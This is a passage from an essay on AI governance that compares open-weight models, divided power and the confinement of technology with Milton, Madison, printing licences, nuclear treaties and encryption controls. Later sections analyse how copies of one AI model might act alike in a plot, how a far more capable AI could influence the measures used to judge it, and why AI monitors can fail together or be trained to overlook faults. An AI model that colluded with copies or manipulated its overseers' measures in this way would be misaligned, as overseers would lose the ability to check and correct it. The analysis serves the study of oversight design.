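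LeCun and Howard want similar policies for nearly opposite reasons. LeCun thinks people greatly overstate the dangers of open models, while Howard thinks that if AI does become very dangerous, leaving it with a few people would be worse than sharing it widely. Evidence that models are becoming more capable therefore weakens LeCun's argument but not necessarily Howard's.

In November LeCun accused Amodei of exaggerating the dangers for years so that governments would outlaw open models "and he would stay in control". *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he compared this to the Ottoman Empire's ban on printing in Arabic. Whether or not he is right about that ban, this kind of suspicion is old. Milton thought that booksellers who wanted a monopoly had helped to push through the licensing order of 1643.

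LeCun's charge has some history behind it. In 2019 OpenAI, where Amodei was then a research executive, held back the full version of its model GPT-2 because it might flood the internet with fake news. Researchers at Cornell later scored the credibility of the full version's writing at 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for a smaller version that OpenAI had already released, according to the Chinese news site 观察者网's *图灵奖得主锐评Anthropic掌门人* (2026). Holding back the full version therefore seems to have achieved little. This does not show that Amodei was insincere, or that he is wrong about much more capable models.

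### The July 2026 open letter

By the summer of 2026 Chinese open-weight models had become very popular, and the Trump administration was debating what to do about them. On 24 July a group of 25 companies and organisations published an open letter against restrictions on open weights. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* lists Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Palantir, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation among the original signers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared the letter in his first post on X (Fortune, 2026).

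The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* pointed out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were missing from the list of signers, and that these three would gain most from a crackdown. OpenAI, Google and Amazon signed later, but Anthropic was not among the more than 270 names on the final list. The signers had interests of their own. Axios noted, for example, that Nvidia sells more chips when there are more models to run.

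The letter reproduced in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) uses open-source software as its precedent. In the 1980s, some programmers rejected the belief that software would advance only under tight control, and published their code for anyone to study and change. Open-source code now supports most of the internet. The signers expect open models to do something similar for AI by letting hospitals, universities and small firms build on advanced models without paying frontier prices or depending on one supplier.

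They concede that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them, and that altered versions are hard to trace. But they argue that openness may still be the safer course:

- Outside researchers can examine an open model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards.
- Attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models that are about as capable.
- Closed models can also fail, or attackers can breach them, and a society that relies on a few of them has a few single points of failure.

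The software precedent supports some parts of this case better than others. When someone finds a flaw in open-source software, its developers publish a fix, and everyone who installs it is safer, even though attackers still have the old version. Wider scrutiny can likewise protect an AI model's users from hidden faults, and an open model can help a hospital find security holes in its own network. But publishing a fix for a dangerous model does not remove the danger, because attackers can keep using the old version.

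### Anthropic's position

In a statement Anthropic published three days after the letter, Amodei denied ever seeking a ban on open-weight models. He called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and agreed with the signers that open weights widen access, increase competition for at least some uses and give customers more control. He also opposed a ban on American companies using Chinese open models. He wrote that such a ban would protect firms like his from competition but would not stop terrorists, who are unlikely to be operating as legitimate American businesses.

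He objects to releasing dangerous models. In testimony to the Senate in 2023, he explained that a company running its own model can watch how people use it, cut them off and change what the model will do, but that once the company releases the weights, it can do none of this and cannot take the model back.

Milton defended printers even though they could not easily recall their books. But losing control of a copy matters more when the copy can do the work itself. A farmer with a manual on deep drilling still has to find the steel, learn the trade and hire a crew, and any of these steps may stop him or give him time to reconsider. A rig that drills on command removes those obstacles for good and bad farmers alike.

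In its statement, Anthropic also disputes the claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders. Amodei fears that in biology a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, using widely available materials, while a defence would take years even if all went well. He does not claim to have proved this and wants tests to settle it.

Howard would answer that governments should guard the laboratories and DNA printers, not the models. That approach depends on attackers still needing something governments can guard after they get a model's help. If the materials really are widely available, there may be nothing left to guard. LeCun thinks people overstate the biological danger too. He argues that a recipe for a bioweapon is fairly easy to get, but that building one is extremely complicated, especially for someone who wants to survive doing it. Amodei fears that a capable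 enough model would help with the building as well.

Amodei proposes mandatory safety testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release. In June Anthropic accepted that government should be able to block unsafe releases, and a test that officials can use to block a release is in effect a licensing requirement. Milton would have asked who ran the tests and whether companies that sell closed models had helped write them.

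But a tester would have a narrower job than Milton's licenser, who had to judge whether every new book was true and decent. The tester would check a few very capable models for specific dangers, such as helping people make biological weapons. That leaves less room for prejudice, as long as the list of dangers stays short.

### What would have to be true of AI

Milton's argument applies wherever AI works like a press, by putting ideas in front of people who then decide what to do. An assistant does this when it explains the news or argues about religion. If a government licensed the assistant's opinions, all of Milton's objections to the licensing order of 1643 would hold against that too.

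For the argument to cover the most capable models too, defence would have to keep up with attack. Milton was willing to let falsehoods be published because he trusted truth to defeat them. Something similar may be true of software, where the same model can find a hole for an attacker or for the person who repairs it. If Amodei is right, it isn't true of biology. The harm from misuse would also have to be survivable and easy enough to trace, since Milton relied on registered printers and punishment afterwards. If these conditions aren't met, the testers would have to be so corrupt or incompetent, or their power so open to abuse, that letting them block dangerous models would be worse than the attacks they prevented. Howard believes something like this about AI, as Milton did about books.

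People would also have to use AI in a way that exercises their judgement. Milton mocked a rich man who found religion too much trouble and handed it over to a clergyman. LeCun expects everyone to have a staff of AI assistants. If people hand their decisions over to these assistants in the same way, they will get less practice at judging for themselves, no matter how many different assistants they can choose from.

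## The case for dividing power among several holders

The Greek historian Polybius, writing in the second century BC, agreed with Darius that every simple form of government turns into another. Darius took this as a reason to keep a king, but Polybius concluded in *The Histories* that a state should combine kingship, aristocracy and democracy so that each restrained the others.

Polybius thought each simple form of government had a fault built into it, like rust in iron or worms in timber. A good king's heirs grow up in luxury and become tyrants. Nobles overthrow them and govern well, until their own heirs grow greedy. The people then take over, but their grandchildren no longer value an equality they have always had. Rich men bribe the crowd, and the violence that follows ends only when the people find a new master.

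Polybius admired Rome because none of its three powers could do much alone. The consuls commanded the army almost without restriction, but the Senate supplied its food, clothing and pay. The Senate also controlled the treasury, but a single tribune, an official who had to follow the people's wishes, could stop it from meeting. The people approved laws and decided on war and peace, but many of them earned money from public contracts that the Senate oversaw, and senators judged the most important civil cases.

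Polybius still expected Rome to decline, and about a century later Julius Caesar used his army to overthrow the republic. The Senate's control of supplies restrained a general only while he needed the Senate's money, and Caesar had grown rich by conquering Gaul.

The French writer Montesquieu took up the idea in *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748), but he divided power by task: making laws, carrying them out and judging cases. He thought people with power push it as far as they can, so other people with power have to stop them. Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay drew on him in *The Federalist*, 85 essays published in 1787 and 1788 to win support for the proposed US Constitution. Like Montesquieu, they defined tyranny as the accumulation of all three powers in the same hands, according to the University of Louisville's *On the Separation of Powers and Checks and Balances*.

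### Madison's mechanism

In *The Federalist 48* (1788), Madison argued that written limits on each branch of government, which he called "parchment barriers," are not enough by themselves to keep power divided. Most American states had relied on them, and he cited Virginia and Pennsylvania, where the legislature had taken over powers that belonged to the other branches.

Virginia's constitution barred anyone from exercising the powers of more than one branch. But the governor and judges depended on the legislature for their pay, so they could not resist when it decided cases that belonged in court. Thomas Jefferson, a former governor, complained that "173 despots would surely be as oppressive as one". In Pennsylvania, an official council that reviewed the record in 1783 and 1784 found that the legislature had passed many laws without first printing them for the public, violated the right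 to a jury trial and changed judges' salaries that were supposed to be fixed.

Anthropic's two limits on military use had a similar weakness. The company could not see how the department used an installed model, so it might never have known if officials had broken the terms.

Madison argued in *The Federalist 51* (1788) that written rules are not enough to keep power divided. The people in each branch also need the means to resist the other branches and a personal motive to do so. A veto is one such means, and ambition is the motive. A president who lets Congress take over his office loses his own power, so he will defend the office even if he cares little about liberty. To keep these motives separate, Madison wanted the members of each branch to have as little say as possible over who serves in the others and what they earn. He made an exception for appointing judges, because judges need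 special qualifications and soon stop depending on whoever chose them, as they hold office for life.

Hobbes thought divided powers were useless because judges need soldiers to enforce their rulings and soldiers need pay. Madison saw this dependence as an advantage because a branch that needs the others in order to act cannot rule alone.

Madison admitted that the branches could not be equally strong, because the legislature dominates in a republic. He therefore wanted to split the legislature into two houses elected in different ways, and to strengthen the president. He doubted that an absolute veto was the right way to do this, because a president might be too timid to use it on ordinary occasions and might abuse it in a crisis. The Constitution instead lets two thirds of each house override a veto.

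Separate branches protect people from their rulers, but they do less to protect a minority from the majority. Madison addressed that problem in *The Federalist 10* (1787). He defined a faction as a group that shares a passion or interest opposed to other people's rights or to the common good. He thought factions could be removed only by abolishing liberty or giving everyone the same opinions, so he looked for a way to limit the damage. Voters can defeat a minority faction, but a majority faction can do as it likes unless its members have trouble finding one another and acting together.

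Madison favoured a large republic because a majority there would be less likely to share an unjust aim, and would find it harder to organise if it did. Six farmers in a valley of ten farms might agree to take the other four's water, but such an agreement is less likely in a country with thousands of farms and many other trades. Madison added that people who know their purpose is dishonest trust each other less the more partners they need.

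Adding people to a plot can greatly raise the chance that someone breaks his word. Suppose each plotter has a 95% chance of keeping his word, whatever the others do. The chance that everybody does so is 77% in a plot of five, but less than 1% in a plot of 100.

### Hamilton against Brutus

Madison's design left open how much power to hand over in the first place. Americans argued about this in 1787 and 1788, while the states were deciding whether to ratify the Constitution.

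Under the Articles of Confederation, Congress could decide how many soldiers and how much money the country needed, but it had to request them from the states, which often failed to deliver. In *The Federalist 23* (1787), Hamilton argued that the national government should raise its own troops and taxes. He wrote that its defence powers "ought to exist without limitation", because nobody can foresee every danger and a government needs means that match its task. He said critics who distrusted the proposed government should challenge its internal structure, not the extent of its powers. If no structure could make such powers safe over so large a country, he thought the states should split into smaller confederacies.

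One formidable critic published sixteen letters in New York under the name Brutus, presumably after the Roman who helped to kill Caesar. Ball's *Letters of Brutus* (2012) quotes Madison's worried remark, three days after the first letter appeared, that its author "strikes at the foundation" of the plan.

In *Brutus I* (1787), Brutus warned that people who give up power can seldom get it back except by force. He expected Congress to use its unlimited taxing power until the states could no longer raise enough money to survive. He thought this would happen even if nobody intended it at first, because everyone who holds power tries to get more and to remove whatever is in the way. Madison held much the same view of power, so the two disagreed mainly about which arrangement would contain it.

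Brutus also cited Montesquieu, who had written that a republic could last only in a small territory. Brutus argued that in a country as large as the United States, voters would know little about their rulers. People in Georgia and New Hampshire "would not know one another's mind", so they could not join forces to vote bad rulers out. They would not trust the government enough to help it enforce the law, so it would have to rely on soldiers.

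Madison's essay on factions came out five weeks after *Brutus I* and seems to answer it, as an editor's note to the letter points out. Both men thought that distance makes it hard for people to act together. Madison welcomed this because he worried about majorities that rob minorities, while Brutus feared it because citizens sometimes need to unite against their government. They may both have been right, in which case a large republic makes oppression by a majority less likely but oppression by rulers harder to stop.

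Brutus's other great fear was a standing army, one that a government keeps in peacetime. In *Brutus 8* (1788), he quoted a speech that the British politician William Pulteney gave to the House of Commons. Pulteney said that an army strong enough to overawe Parliament would obey only until Parliament offended its favourite general, and then "the army will dismiss the parliament". He reminded the House that an army it had raised and paid had done this once before.

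In *Brutus 10* (1788), Brutus also cited an American near miss from the end of the Revolutionary War, when an anonymous writer urged army officers to keep their weapons until they received justice. The plan failed because George Washington refused to support it, but Brutus did not want to depend on every future general doing the same. He drafted a clause that would have limited peacetime troops to those needed to guard arsenals and frontier posts or to meet a threatened invasion. Even these would have required the consent of two thirds of Congress.

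*The Federalist* answered that only a professional army can defeat a professional army, and that Americans would have lost the Revolution if they had relied on militias alone. The University of Louisville's *On Standing Armies and Militias* notes that the essays also accused critics of ignoring the text of the Constitution, which gave Congress, not the president, the power to raise armies and limited their funding to two years at a time.

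### What each side won

The states ratified the Constitution in 1788, giving its supporters the army they wanted, with a two-year limit on army funding. Brutus's two-thirds clause never became law.

Opponents of the Constitution won the Bill of Rights. Several states ratified narrowly and asked for amendments. Madison had doubted that a written list of rights would restrain a determined majority, but he drafted one in 1789, partly to gain the opponents' support. By 1791 the states had approved ten amendments. They protect speech, the press and trial by jury, stop the government from housing soldiers in private homes in peacetime without the owner's consent, and reserve to the states or the people any powers not given to the national government.

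These rights are parchment barriers too, but federal judges, who hold office for life, can enforce them. Judge Lin could rule against the government on First Amendment grounds because the president could not dismiss her or cut her pay.

Brutus was too pessimistic about armies. No American general has overthrown the government, although the country now keeps a peacetime military of more than a million people. He was closer to the truth about the states, which have survived but lost a great deal of power to the national government.

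### Several AI projects instead of one

Opponents of a single AGI project share Brutus's fear of handing over power that nobody can take back. They argue that most people behave well partly because they depend on others who have about as much power and can object. The leaders of a project far ahead of everyone else would no longer face that pressure, and the project would attract people who want power for its own sake. Even if its leaders behaved well, everyone else would depend on their goodwill. A project run by many countries would be better, but it would still need the consent of their citizens, which would be hard to get while AI was advancing very rapidly.

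If several AI projects existed, a company that abused its position could lose customers and staff to a rival. But a handful of companies can collude, and competition may make it harder for them to agree on safety standards. Letting many firms adapt and sell one project's model would spread power less, because the project could still end their access.

Competition is weaker than the checks Madison had in mind. OpenAI can take customers from Anthropic, but it cannot veto what Anthropic builds. Nuclear states can at least threaten to retaliate against one another. If power is to be divided among AI companies, somebody will have to give them, or the bodies that oversee them, a way to stop a project.

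Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants to change the technology itself. Since 2023 he has argued for speeding up inventions that help people defend themselves without relying on a central protector. Examples include air filters against pandemics, secure software and tools that let internet users check claims together. He points to Switzerland, where mountains made defence easier and power stayed relatively local. His programme is partly an answer to Hobbes, since people who are hard to attack need a sovereign less. But it depends on defence being possible at a reasonable cost. If Amodei is right that a virus could take far less time to make than a defence against it, air filters would have to be in place before the attack.

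Dividing power can also go too far. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) borrows an idea from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who think liberty survives only in a "narrow corridor" where the state and society balance each other. A state that is too strong becomes a "despotic Leviathan" that society cannot restrain, while one that is too weak is an "absent Leviathan" that cannot keep order. *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) gives China after 1949 and Iran after 1979 as examples of despotic states and the Democratic Republic of the Congo as an absent one. It places the United States and Britain inside the corridor.

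Bullock and colleagues think AGI could push a country out of the corridor on either side. A government could use it to watch everyone and to automate decisions that now depend on the judgement of individual officials. If AGI instead spread quickly to companies and other groups, they might become too powerful for the government to control. Bullock warns in *Future-Proofing Governance in the Age of AGI* that a government that adopts AI too slowly will let bad actors "run circles" around it, but that adopting it too fast, without safeguards, risks building a surveillance state.

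Brutus's argument about soldiers helps explain the danger of despotism. He thought a free government had to keep its citizens' trust because it needed their help to enforce the law, and that an army would free it from that need. AI that could do the work of officials and police would have the same effect, and the government would not have to rely on soldiers who might refuse an order. Bullock and colleagues recommend meaningful human oversight of automated decisions, technologies that protect privacy, and new ways for citizens to take part in government. These address the despotic state more directly than the absent state.

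### Copies and coordination

Madison's holders of power were people. They differed in ability, but not enormously, and none of them could make a copy of himself.

The ability to copy AI models undermines Madison's argument about factions. If a plot needs 100 people and each independently has a 95% chance of keeping their word, the chance that all of them do is below 1%. But 100 copies of one AI model, facing the same situation, will tend to choose alike. If they always do, and one copy has a 95% chance of joining the plot, the chance that all 100 join is also 95%. They would not need to trust each other or even communicate.

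A faction of people can grow only by persuading others or having children, but a faction of AI systems can grow as fast as its owner can buy computers. Forethought's fixed votes were a response to this worry. A thousand AI systems may therefore amount to one holder of power. The number of separately trained models, and the number of different people who control them, matter more than the number of systems. Only about half a dozen companies are at the frontier, and Madison thought small groups could conspire most easily.

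### Checks that fail together

Large differences in ability cause another problem. Rost (2026), in *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance*, considers a superintelligent AI with a limited official role, such as checking whether countries comply with a treaty. Rost argues that the usual checks would fail even if the AI tried to do its job and human institutions had the legal right to suspend or replace it.

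The checks on a central bank can make up for one another's weaknesses. If a bank explains its reasoning badly, legislators can still question its leaders, see whether it has met its inflation target and appoint someone else. But all these checks require legislators who can judge the bank's work. If an AI's reasoning were far beyond its overseers' understanding, they could not follow its explanations, test its answers or tell when to replace it.

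If three checks each miss one abuse in ten and fail independently, one abuse in 1,000 gets past all three. If they all miss the same abuses, one in ten gets past.

Rost compares such an AI to Rome's emergency dictators, who held full power for up to six months. Cincinnatus became dictator in 458 BC, ended a military crisis within 16 days and resigned. Rost thinks the system worked as long as dictators were not vastly more capable than other Romans and would suffer politically if they refused to step down. Both conditions might fail for a superintelligent AI.

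People can sometimes judge results without understanding how someone achieved them. A farmer who could never design a drilling rig can tell whether it has struck water. Rost accepts this when the gap in ability is moderate, but argues that a far more capable AI could influence the measures people use to judge it. Legislators might also keep giving it new tasks because it had done earlier ones well, until they had little left to decide. The argument is persuasive for a gap that large, but Rost assumes the gap without trying to show that it will occur.

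A smaller gap could still upset the balance between human institutions. A court would struggle to check a president whose AI was much better at making legal arguments and hiding evidence than the court's AI was at rebutting those arguments and finding that evidence. Madison's remedy for unequal branches was to divide the stronger and fortify the weaker. Applied here, that would mean giving courts and legislatures AI about as capable as the president's.

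### AI systems that check one another

Rost deliberately considers only one superintelligent AI, but suggests that several with different goals could check each other. This would remove the single point of failure and might make domination less likely. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) earlier proposed an "AI Leviathan", a group of AI systems that cooperate to restrain any that turn selfish or malicious. The group would be a single authority with many members, and the paper lists collusion, concentrated power and failure of the whole system among the risks.

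Using several AI systems could plausibly address the gap in ability, since a monitor as capable as the AI it watches could follow reasoning that people cannot. It would help less with the problem of copying, because two copies of one model will often miss the same faults, and models from different companies may share some faults too if the companies train them in similar ways. People would also need a way to tell whether the monitor was right, though they might manage this if it only had to point to evidence they could check themselves.

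The monitor also needs a motive. Madison could count on officials' ambition, but people hope to prevent AI from being ambitious. Developers would have to train the monitor to look for faults, and whoever controlled the training could also teach it to overlook some. Madison thought that judges whose pay depended on the legislature would be independent in name only. A monitor that belongs to the company it watches is even more dependent, because the company can retrain it or switch it off. An effective monitor would have to run on someone else's computers, and its owner would need both something to gain from exposing the company and the power to stop it.

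## Whether a dangerous technology can be confined

Reserving a technology for one authority, or for a few holders who check each other, is possible only if somebody can keep everyone else from getting it. English governments tried to do this with printing, many governments have tried with nuclear weapons, and the US government tried with encryption. Their results differed in large part because they had very different chokepoints to control.

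| | Printing in England | Nuclear weapons | Encryption in the 1990s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint | Presses, type and trained printers | Enriched uranium and plutonium | None |
| Who policed it | The printers' own guild | Inspectors, exporting states and intelligence agencies | US export officials |
| What leaked | Illegal and imported books | Bomb designs, and later centrifuge technology | Source code |
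| How long it held | 1557 to 1695, with gaps | Four years for the American monopoly, but only nine states have the bomb after 81 years | Less than ten years after strong encryption reached home computers |

### The guild that policed English printing

In 1538 Henry VIII required printers to get a licence for religious and other books and restricted book imports, according to Deazley's *Commentary on Henrician Proclamation 1538* (2008). The Crown had few officials to enforce such a rule. In 1557 Queen Mary gave the Stationers' Company, the London guild of the book trade, exclusive control over printing in England (Deazley, *Commentary on the Stationers' Royal Charter 1557*, 2008). The guild could also search houses for seditious or heretical books, according to Shakespeare Documented, an online archive. This arrangement let the Crown enforce its rules without paying for officials and protected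 the guild's members from competitors.

Printing had a fairly good chokepoint because a press was heavy, noisy and useless without metal type, which few craftsmen could cast. The Court of Star Chamber, in which royal councillors and judges sat without a jury, tightened the rules twice. Its 1586 decree banned any book that broke the regulations of the printers' guild, as Deazley notes in *Commentary on Star Chamber Decree 1586* (2008). Its 1637 decree allowed only twenty master printers and fixed how many presses and apprentices each could have, according to History of Information. Nobody could make, sell or own a press or type without permission, as the Grolier Club's *A decree of Starre-Chamber concerning printing* explains.

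Forbidden books kept appearing anyway. In 1588 Puritans writing as "Martin Marprelate" began printing attacks on the bishops, moving their press by cart between country houses. Officials took most of a year to catch the printers. Star Chamber admitted in the preamble to its 1637 decree that the earlier decrees had proved defective (Clegg 2009, *The printers and press control in the 1630s*). Other books came from Holland, where no English court could limit the number of presses. In 1638 Star Chamber had the radical John Lilburne whipped through London for helping to import them.

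The system depended on the government as much as on the presses. Parliament abolished Star Chamber in 1641, four years after the second decree, and printing boomed. George Thomason, a London bookseller, collected about 22,000 pamphlets, newspapers and books over the next two decades. Parliament brought back licensing in 1643, with the order that Milton attacked. The Licensing Act of 1662 drew on both that order and the 1637 decree, according to Primary Sources on Copyright, an archive of historical documents. The Act also banned printing or importing "heretical seditious schismatical or offensive" books, as quoted in Free Speech History's *1662*.

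The 1662 act was temporary, so Parliament had to keep renewing it. It lapsed in 1679, came back in 1685 and ended for good in 1695. Smuggling had never forced the government to give up. Locke had lobbied against the act, partly because the guild's monopoly on Latin classics forced scholars to pay high prices for bad editions. The House of Commons gave similarly practical reasons for letting it lapse, complaining that the guild extorted money from publishers, that officials searched private houses, and that customs officers held imported books until they went mouldy.

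Cinar (2025), in *Understanding technology regulation through history*, finds that English rulers supported printing until it threatened them, then formed an alliance with the Stationers' Company. The alliance suited both so well that it took political upheaval to correct its abuses. People without money and a direct stake in printing had little influence on the rules. The 1637 decree supports this account. According to the historian Joseph Loewenstein, quoted in Primary Sources on Copyright, everything new in it, with two exceptions, "served the monopolies of the London stationers".

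A guild like this has more reason to pursue a rival who reprints its bestsellers than to pursue a heretic whose pamphlets don't reduce its sales. The same problem could arise if a few AI companies helped decide who else may train a frontier model. Cinar's *What the history of the printing press can teach us about AI* (McGill University, 2025) draws a similar comparison and recommends giving many different groups a say in regulation. But Cinar does not assume that officials enforced the old laws consistently, so the study is better evidence about who wrote the rules than about how well they worked.

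The rules kept the number of lawful printers small for much of this period. They were much worse at keeping forbidden books from readers, because one hidden press or one ship could supply thousands of copies.

### Why atomic secrets leaked and bombs spread slowly

The physicist Leo Szilard tried to keep the science behind nuclear weapons secret before anyone had built one. In 1939 he asked colleagues not to publish their work on fission, the splitting of atoms that powers a bomb, but a French team published anyway. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, cites the researcher Katja Grace's conclusion that his efforts had limited or ambiguous success at best. American physicists did later stop publishing, but in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that fission had vanished from American journals, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin.

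Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico, spied for the Soviet Union and gave it a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The first Soviet bomb was close to a copy. According to Hatz, the philosopher Toby Ord concludes that an AI project with security as good as Los Alamos's would still leak its key ideas. Rival teams would then be close behind, leaving little time for safety research. Ord therefore rejects any plan that postpones safety work until just before someone builds very powerful AI.

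Ord's conclusion about ideas is well supported. But the Soviets had Fuchs's description in 1945 and did not test a bomb until August 1949. They still had to find enough uranium, build a reactor and extract plutonium from its fuel.

The alternative to plutonium is enriched uranium, which is also hard to make. Bombs normally use uranium that is about 90% uranium-235, the kind that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, but natural uranium is only about 0.7% uranium-235. Almost all the rest is uranium-238, which behaves nearly identically in chemical reactions and weighs only about 1% more. A plant must therefore separate the two by weight, typically by spinning uranium gas through a series of centrifuges. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a bomb. A plant needs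 about 3.5 tonnes of natural uranium to get that much, even if it wastes no uranium-235.

The Manhattan Project's budget shows how hard it was to produce the material for a bomb. More than four fifths of the money went on producing uranium and plutonium, and about 4% went on Los Alamos, which designed the bombs. Most of what Klaus Fuchs passed to the Soviet Union concerned design, so the Soviets still had to produce the material themselves.

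Factories are also easier to monitor than ideas. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, point out that other countries can usually notice when reactors, fuel, centrifuges and scientists cross a border. They add that peaceful and military uses are clearly distinct, because a power station does not need bomb-grade uranium. The distinction is less clear than they suggest, since the centrifuges that enrich uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. But enrichment plants are hard to move, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's plants at Natanz and Fordow.

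### The bargain of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In March 1963, when four states had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy said that a president in the 1970s might face a world in which "15 or 20 or 25 nations" had them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 was an attempt to prevent this. It offered different terms to two groups:

- States that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 could keep their weapons. They promised not to help others get them and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.
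- All other members promised not to build or acquire nuclear weapons, and to let the IAEA check that they were not diverting nuclear material. In return, they kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology and gained a promise of help with it.

An American plan for an international authority had failed in 1946. Hatz cites Boudreaux and colleagues, who think the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other and both wanted to stop further spread. A similar agreement on AI would probably require the leading countries to see mutual restraint as in their interest. The treaty also drew lasting criticism for dividing the world into states that may have the bomb and states that may not.

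The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five of today's nine nuclear states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. South Africa secretly built six bombs but dismantled them before joining the treaty in 1991.

Controls on nuclear technology have sometimes failed. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan and later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. But a country that obtained the technology still had to build a plant and run it for years, which gave other governments time to notice and respond. Libya gave up its nuclear programme in 2003, after Western agencies intercepted a ship carrying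 centrifuge parts.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is only part of the reason so few countries have nuclear weapons. Kennedy warned that as many as 25 might get them, and nine have them now, but his figure was a possibility, so the difference doesn't measure the treaty's effect. Germany and Japan could have made bomb material long ago, but they had American protection and little wish to provoke their neighbours. Controls on uranium and plutonium work partly because most governments don't want a bomb badly enough to accept the drawbacks. Many more will want frontier AI because, unlike a bomb, it can make money.

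### Encryption and the limits of export control

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Adding one bit to a key doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. In the early 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition and generally let companies export ordinary software only if its keys had no more than 40 bits. There are about 1.1 trillion possible 40-bit keys, but in 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez found the key to an encrypted web message in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few larger computers.

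The government also wanted to be able to read criminals' messages at home. In 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which the National Security Agency had designed to encrypt telephone calls. Two agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, and police with legal authority for a wiretap could ask for both halves. Each chip sent a block of data that police could use to identify its key, and the receiving chip would not work without a valid block. But in 1994 the computer scientist Matt Blaze showed that someone could try about 65,000 random blocks and find a fake one that passed the check. Few people bought Clipper phones anyway, because they could get encryption whose keys the government did not hold.

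Encryption software required no scarce material, like uranium, that the export limits could control. Anyone with a computer could run it and copy it for free. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program called PGP in 1991, and it soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. The export rules treated printed books differently from software, so in 1997 PGP's supporters took the source code of a newer version to Europe on paper and scanned it.

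By then companies in many countries were selling strong encryption, and American companies complained that they were losing customers to foreign competitors. Banks and online shops needed strong encryption to protect payments. A federal judge had also ruled that source code was speech under the First Amendment. In January 2000 the government lifted most of the limits on ordinary commercial products. The change fits Cinar's account of printing, since people with money and a direct stake in the technology had pushed for it.

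The export controls on encryption did have some effect. Many people abroad used weak encryption for years because it came with their web browsers. The controls also did some lasting harm. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could trick many websites into using the old export-grade encryption, which the sites' software still supported.

### Chips and weights

Training a frontier model, like making a nuclear bomb, depends on a physical chokepoint, but the finished model is a file that people can copy, like encryption software.

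AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that AI has no excludable input, meaning one that some people can reliably keep from others. It describes the nuclear system as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something others can't get elsewhere. It accepts that advanced chips come closest. One company in Taiwan, TSMC, makes most of them, using machines from one Dutch company, ASML. But smugglers have taken large numbers of chips to China, and Chinese companies may eventually learn to make their own.

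The article exaggerates the contrast with AI when it describes nuclear technology as dependent on scarce raw materials. Uranium is about as common in the earth's crust as tin, but the ability to enrich it is scarce, much like the ability to make advanced chips. Officials can also count chips, and a data centre with tens of thousands of them uses a lot of electricity and is hard to hide. Klyman and Piliero, who mostly reject the nuclear comparison, agree that governments can use chips to limit who builds the most advanced models.

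Two other differences between chips and uranium are harder to answer. Factories make millions of advanced chips for ordinary customers, so inspectors would have to find a few misused chips among a huge number of lawful ones. Bomb-grade uranium has no comparable private market. Better algorithms also let developers do the same work with fewer chips, whereas physics sets a minimum amount of uranium for a bomb. A limit that only a few companies could reach this year might be within reach of hundreds in a few years.

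Limits on chips may slow a rival even if some chips get through. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* argues that export controls can still delay rivals but no longer decide who leads in AI. It notes that Chinese models made up 41% of the past year's downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Hatz describes Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposal, which would use chips as part of a bargain like the one in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Participating countries would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely and restrict the supply of chips to countries that stayed out.

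Chip controls are much less effective at confining a model once it exists. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a playing card. Fuchs gave the Soviets a description of a bomb, and they still needed four years to build one. Someone who stole a frontier model's weights would have the finished product and need only enough chips to run it, far fewer than its developer used to train it.

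Anyone can download an open-weight model, so nobody has to steal it. Its developer can attach a licence, but Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel point out in *Beyond the Binary* (2025) that the terms are hard to enforce. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its open models, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used one anyway.

A developer can also lose part of its lead while keeping its weights secret, because a competitor can train its own model on the answers of the better one, a method called distillation. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of doing this with Anthropic's models, according to The Decoder. A developer can try to spot customers who collect answers for this purpose, but it can't sell access to a model without letting customers see the model's answers.

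### How long a lead lasts

Open-weight models are currently a few months behind the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took the leading open models on 3 December and looked up when a publicly available closed model had first matched each one's score on a general index of ability. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177.

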